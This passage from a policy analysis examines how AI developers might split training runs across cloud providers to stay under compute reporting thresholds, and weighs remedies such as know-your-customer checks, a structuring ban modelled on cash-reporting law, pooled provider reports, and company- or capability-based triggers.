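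Chip smuggling shows that some buyers will break the law when the reward is large enough. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count seventeen defendants, across six investigations, charged in connection with the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. A smuggled chip is more useful than a secret cloud account because the buyer can keep it for years and no provider can cut off access. For a company willing to take that legal risk, smuggling is an alternative to splitting a job across cloud accounts.

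### What may change under the new rule

The November 2026 rule gives Chinese companies their first strong reason to keep each overseas rental small. The limit is about 330 B200s for one data centre or a group of linked ones. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times that limit, and Datasection's 5,000 in Osaka are about fifteen times. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the government's earlier position, so smaller rentals can generally continue without a licence.

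To keep the same capacity without a licence, INF Tech would need about seven unlinked data centres, each with no other Chinese customers if the rule counts such customers together. Tencent would need about fifteen to replace its capacity in Osaka. Either company could seek contracts with several operators for about 300 chips each. This would still be a form of splitting, but into contracts worth millions of dollars a year each, which would be much less trouble than hundreds of self-service accounts.

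The companies also have simpler options, such as getting their supplier to apply for a licence or renting compute in the United States, where the rule appears not to apply. It is too early to tell which they prefer, because existing suppliers still have time to obtain licences.

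## Rules that would make splitting harder or pointless

For decades, US law has required banks to add some transactions together and has punished customers who split transactions to avoid reporting. Lawmakers could apply both rules to compute.

### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than that in one business day. Two deposits of $6,000 at different branches therefore count as $12,000. The bank has to combine only its own transactions, so if someone deposits $6,000 at each of two unrelated banks, neither has to file a report.

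Congress addressed that gap in 1986 with Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code, which makes it an offence to structure transactions at one or more banks to evade the reports, or to help someone else do so. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison, even if the money is lawful. In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay off a casino debt with cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, bought from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the customer knew about the reports and meant to evade them.

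Most of the reports are of little use. Banks and other financial businesses file about 20 million a year, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked up only about 5% of those filed in the previous decade. Some waste is unavoidable because nobody can tell in advance which reports an investigator will need, but the banks pay for all of them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with all financial-crime rules.

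The structuring offence also caught many people who had earned their money lawfully. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money for structuring, and found that the money came from lawful business in about nine out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A ban on compute structuring could likewise catch honest companies, because they also divide their work among cloud providers, to get a better price or because one provider has run out of chips.

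### How compute differs from cash

Providers would have to add up a customer's compute use over a year or more, not over a single day as banks do with cash. An account with eight H100s supplies about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP a day, a tiny fraction of any threshold now in force. The count should also roll forward continuously, because if it restarted every January, a developer could halve its apparent use by training from October to March.

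In other respects compute is easier to police than cash, because training takes months on scarce, expensive machines, while a cash deposit takes minutes. There would also be far fewer reports, because few customers spend the roughly $2 million needed to use 10^24 FLOP on rented H100s, whereas any car dealer may deposit more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

### The Egan and Heim proposal

Under Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, know-your-customer (KYC) checks would begin when a customer's total compute reached the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Heim and Egan later supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order. Government and industry would review the figure regularly. They might lower it as better algorithms got more from the same compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with capable models.

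The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and issue warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Besides the identity and ownership details described earlier, the provider would ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it. It would then watch for contracts that grew too large for the stated project and for signs that a customer was doing a different kind of work from what they had described.

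The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, could not explain its funding, or wanted far more compute than today's best models need. Companies on the Entity List would need an export licence to go above the threshold. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, partly because cloud access, unlike a chip that has been sold, can be withdrawn at any time.

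A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could issue fines, make spot checks and order a provider to suspend a customer, and it might pay employees who reported violations. Egan and Heim wanted substantial fines early on so that providers would not ignore the rules, as banks had ignored theirs in the 1970s.

The proposal is weak against splitting. Egan and Heim expect nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so the warnings would seldom matter. That is probably true of honest customers, but a developer who splits a run deliberately makes itself look like a small customer. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, three providers could each supply a third of the run without reaching even the 50 percent warning. Egan and Heim rely on fraud detection and information-sharing to catch splitting, and both work much better if providers have already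 checked the smaller accounts.

### Starting the checks at a lower level

A lower threshold for identity checks would block the use of a few large, unverified accounts. The table assumes that every account stays just below the threshold. The costs use the same H100 rental prices as before.

| Checks begin at | Cost of that much H100 time | Unchecked accounts needed for 10^25 FLOP | Unchecked accounts needed for 10^26 FLOP |
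|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $190–250 million | 1 | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $19–25 million | 2 | 11 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.9–2.5 million | 11 | 101 |
| 10^23 FLOP | $190,000–250,000 | 101 | 1,001 |

A customer reaches 10^24 FLOP with about 325 H100s running for 90 days, and 10^23 with about 32. Starting ownership checks at 10^24 seems sensible, because a provider normally negotiates a contract with a customer who wants 325 connected chips, and asking who owns the company would add little work. Starting at 10^23 would better protect the European threshold of 10^25, but would also cover many universities and small companies.

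The law could set the threshold in chip-hours for each type of chip, so that cloud providers could check a customer without first deciding whether the job was training.

### Owners and resellers

Counting all accounts with the same beneficial owner as one customer would stop a developer from splitting a job among its own subsidiaries. Verifying forty companies achieves little if the provider still treats them as forty customers. The same principle would close the gaps for affiliates in California's SB 53 and for sister companies in the US remote-access rule.

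This depends on knowing the real owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register would help, in which companies registered in the United States were to start reporting their owners to the Treasury in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers would have to rely more on what customers told them, and a developer willing to use front companies could still lie. But it would have to lie to every provider, on documents that investigators could later compare.

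Resellers need duties of their own, or a developer could avoid a strict provider by buying the same machines through a lax reseller. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reasonably objects that resellers guard their customer lists and would lose business if they had to give them to their suppliers. A reseller could avoid sharing names by verifying its customers, giving each a permanent code based on the ultimate owner, and passing the code to the provider with the chip-hours. If all resellers derived the codes in the same way, the provider could add up each owner's use across them. Only the authorities could ask who was behind a code.

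The coalition also wants the law to distinguish resellers from companies that build products on rented servers. A business that runs a photo-editing website on cloud machines doesn't let its users train models of their choosing, so a compute rule can safely exempt it.

### Pooling reports across providers

None of these changes would reveal a customer who gave its true name to ten providers and used a tenth of the compute at each. Someone would have to combine the providers' figures to detect that.

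Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two providers compare their customer lists and see only the customers who appear on both. They propose using it for customers near the threshold, so that a provider could learn whether such a customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. But a developer who split a run evenly among ten providers would not be near the threshold at any of them. The comparison therefore has to include much smaller customers, which is another reason to begin checks at around 10^24 FLOP.

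Egan and Heim think the antitrust problem is solvable, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They want similar guidance for compute. Reporting to a government office instead would avoid most of the problem, because the providers would learn nothing about each other's customers. But the office would have to protect a sensitive list of who was training large models and where.

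Heim and Egan also recommend that providers report every six months how much compute they supply to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might be a sign of structuring. These totals would be easy to collect and would not identify individual customers, but they could not stop a particular run, because a developer could start and finish a 100-day run between two reports.

### A ban on compute structuring

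An explicit ban would matter most where splitting prevents a duty from arising, as it could have under the 2024 US proposal. Under a ban modelled on section 5324, a developer who divided the work to prevent a report would commit an offence, and so would a contractor who knowingly helped. For the US remote-access rule, a ban would also settle whether renting below the limit at several unlinked data centres is evasion or a lawful use of the allowance. It would add less in Europe and California, where splitting doesn't remove the developer's duties.

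A ban on splitting should be drafted carefully to cover only developers who divide a single training run to avoid a legal duty. A company that trains a smaller model because it doesn't want the paperwork has done nothing wrong, just as a bank customer may withdraw $9,000 because that is all they need. Prosecutors could look for evidence of purpose in budgets and internal messages, but they would rarely find it without a tip. The ban would therefore work best alongside whistleblower rewards, which Congress strengthened for money-laundering cases in 2022.

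### Objections to checking cloud customers

Industry objected strongly to the 2024 proposal, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comments set out the main objections. Some are much stronger against the proposal, which set no minimum size for identity checks, than against checks on only large users of AI chips.

On privacy, the coalition argues that checking every customer to find the foreign ones would "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". It worries especially about people under repressive governments who rely on virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet activity and which the proposal might have covered. It also expects criminals to steal more identities to pass the checks. These are serious objections to a rule that could reach bloggers, but a rule that began at $2 million of AI-chip time would not affect bloggers. If it applied to Americans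 and foreigners alike, providers would not need to tell them apart. It would still expose the owners of private companies, who may have good commercial reasons for secrecy.

The coalition's cost figures are also much higher than the government's. The Commerce Department estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check, while the coalition cites a survey of banks in which a check took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. One of its members estimated that a small provider would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. Heim and Egan reply that very few customers would reach their threshold and that those who did could afford the check. Even at 10^23 FLOP, a $4,500 check would add only about 2 percent to the customer's bill. The setup cost is a stronger objection, because the small GPU clouds that would struggle to pay it are also likely places for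 a developer to open many accounts. Those clouds could share a verification service or decline customers above the level at which checks begin.

The time a check takes also matters. If a customer is on course to reach the threshold in 90 days, a warning at 50 percent leaves 45 days for the check. That is enough for the fastest checks in the survey but not for the slowest.

Strict American rules might drive customers to foreign providers, which could be less secure or more exposed to pressure from other governments. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Heim and Egan accept that the United States could not act alone for long. They expect privacy laws and the need for nearby data centres to keep some customers with American providers at first, and they note that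 the United States can threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. The November 2026 rule has since put similar pressure on overseas data centres, though only for Chinese and other restricted customers.

Allison and Triolo suggest an arrangement that allies might find easier to accept. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other, and cloud companies would only confirm that the report had been made. This would help against runs split between countries, because the developer would have to declare the whole run at home. But a developer from a country outside the agreement would have nobody to report to.

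The coalition's most technical objection is that providers can't see what their customers are doing, and so can't know who is training a dangerous model. It asks the government to let providers rely on a signed statement from the customer. Heim and colleagues disagree, and later experiments with workload classifiers support them to some extent. But the coalition was right that the proposal asked too much, because a provider can't tell from power readings whether a model could help hackers. It would be better for the provider to count chip-hours and for the customer to declare what the job is and which other providers it is using. A developer hiding a split run would then have to lie to each provider in a declaration, which the law could punish as a separate offence.

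The 2024 proposal drew its legal authority from a statute that gives the president emergency powers over transactions involving foreign interests, and the coalition argued that these powers don't extend to a purely American customer. Heim and colleagues want the checks to cover domestic customers as well, since an American developer can also split a run, but that would probably take an act of Congress.

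### Triggers based on the company

Another approach is to stop using total training compute to decide who has duties. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers as companies, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. California already combines a training-compute threshold with a test of company revenue.

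Splitting a run across cloud accounts doesn't change what the company spends. All the bills end up in its financial records, where an auditor can find them without any data from the machines. Renting the chips for 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $190 million to $290 million, so a reporting requirement triggered by spending $100 million a year would cover a company that paid for such a run, however many providers it used.

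A spending test would be less reliable at 10^25 FLOP, where the final run costs $19 million to $29 million. If all development takes two to four times the compute of the final run, the total would be about $40 million to $115 million, which could be above or below the spending threshold. A revenue test is worse for this purpose because a new company can spend its investors' money on a very large run before it has sold anything. Both tests also cover large companies whose AI work is harmless. If the developer hides its spending behind front companies, the regulator still has to find the real owner, just as it would if it were counting compute.

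America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) comes close to proposing a company-based trigger. One of its options would require "top" AI companies to report regularly, perhaps every month, on their most capable unreleased models, including test scores and the compute used to run them. A covered company would have to report a capable model however many data centres it had used for training. The institute cites Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, as a company the government can't currently see into. The proposal doesn't define which companies are "top", and an unknown developer would probably not be covered.

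### Triggers based on tested capability

The United States now has a scheme based on what a model can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), published on 2 June, told officials to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

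A test measures the finished model, however many accounts the developer used to train it, so splitting a run would be pointless for a developer who takes part in testing. A test can also identify a capable model that took too little compute to reach a FLOP threshold.

But the scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. A developer that splits a training run to hide it is very unlikely to offer the model to the government. Even a cooperative developer can't be sure before training whether its model will be covered, because the tests are secret and the outcome depends on what the trained model can do.

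Most details of the framework are still unknown. The government finalised it in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is limited to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that companies in the discussions received no clear definition of either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including the leading Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

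Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best of these were about two months ahead of any public model. The order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, but it ties government access to a planned release. The institute fears that a company could avoid the framework by saying it did not intend to release that version, or by altering the model slightly. The tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology might not be covered.

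The government has shown that it can go beyond voluntary review. On 12 June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after learning that users could get around their safeguards. It lifted most of the restrictions by the end of the month. According to the institute, the reported text named only those two models, not their successors, so it would not have covered a more capable model that Anthropic had just finished training.

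De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recommends using a public compute or capability threshold to choose which models to examine, then testing those models for dangerous abilities. She accepts that developers can structure compute to stay under a threshold, but with a published figure, an honest developer at least knows before training whether its model would be examined. The tests would show which of the examined models were dangerous, but they would not find a run the developer had hidden. One bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would return to a federal threshold of 10^26 operations and add independent audits and security tests.
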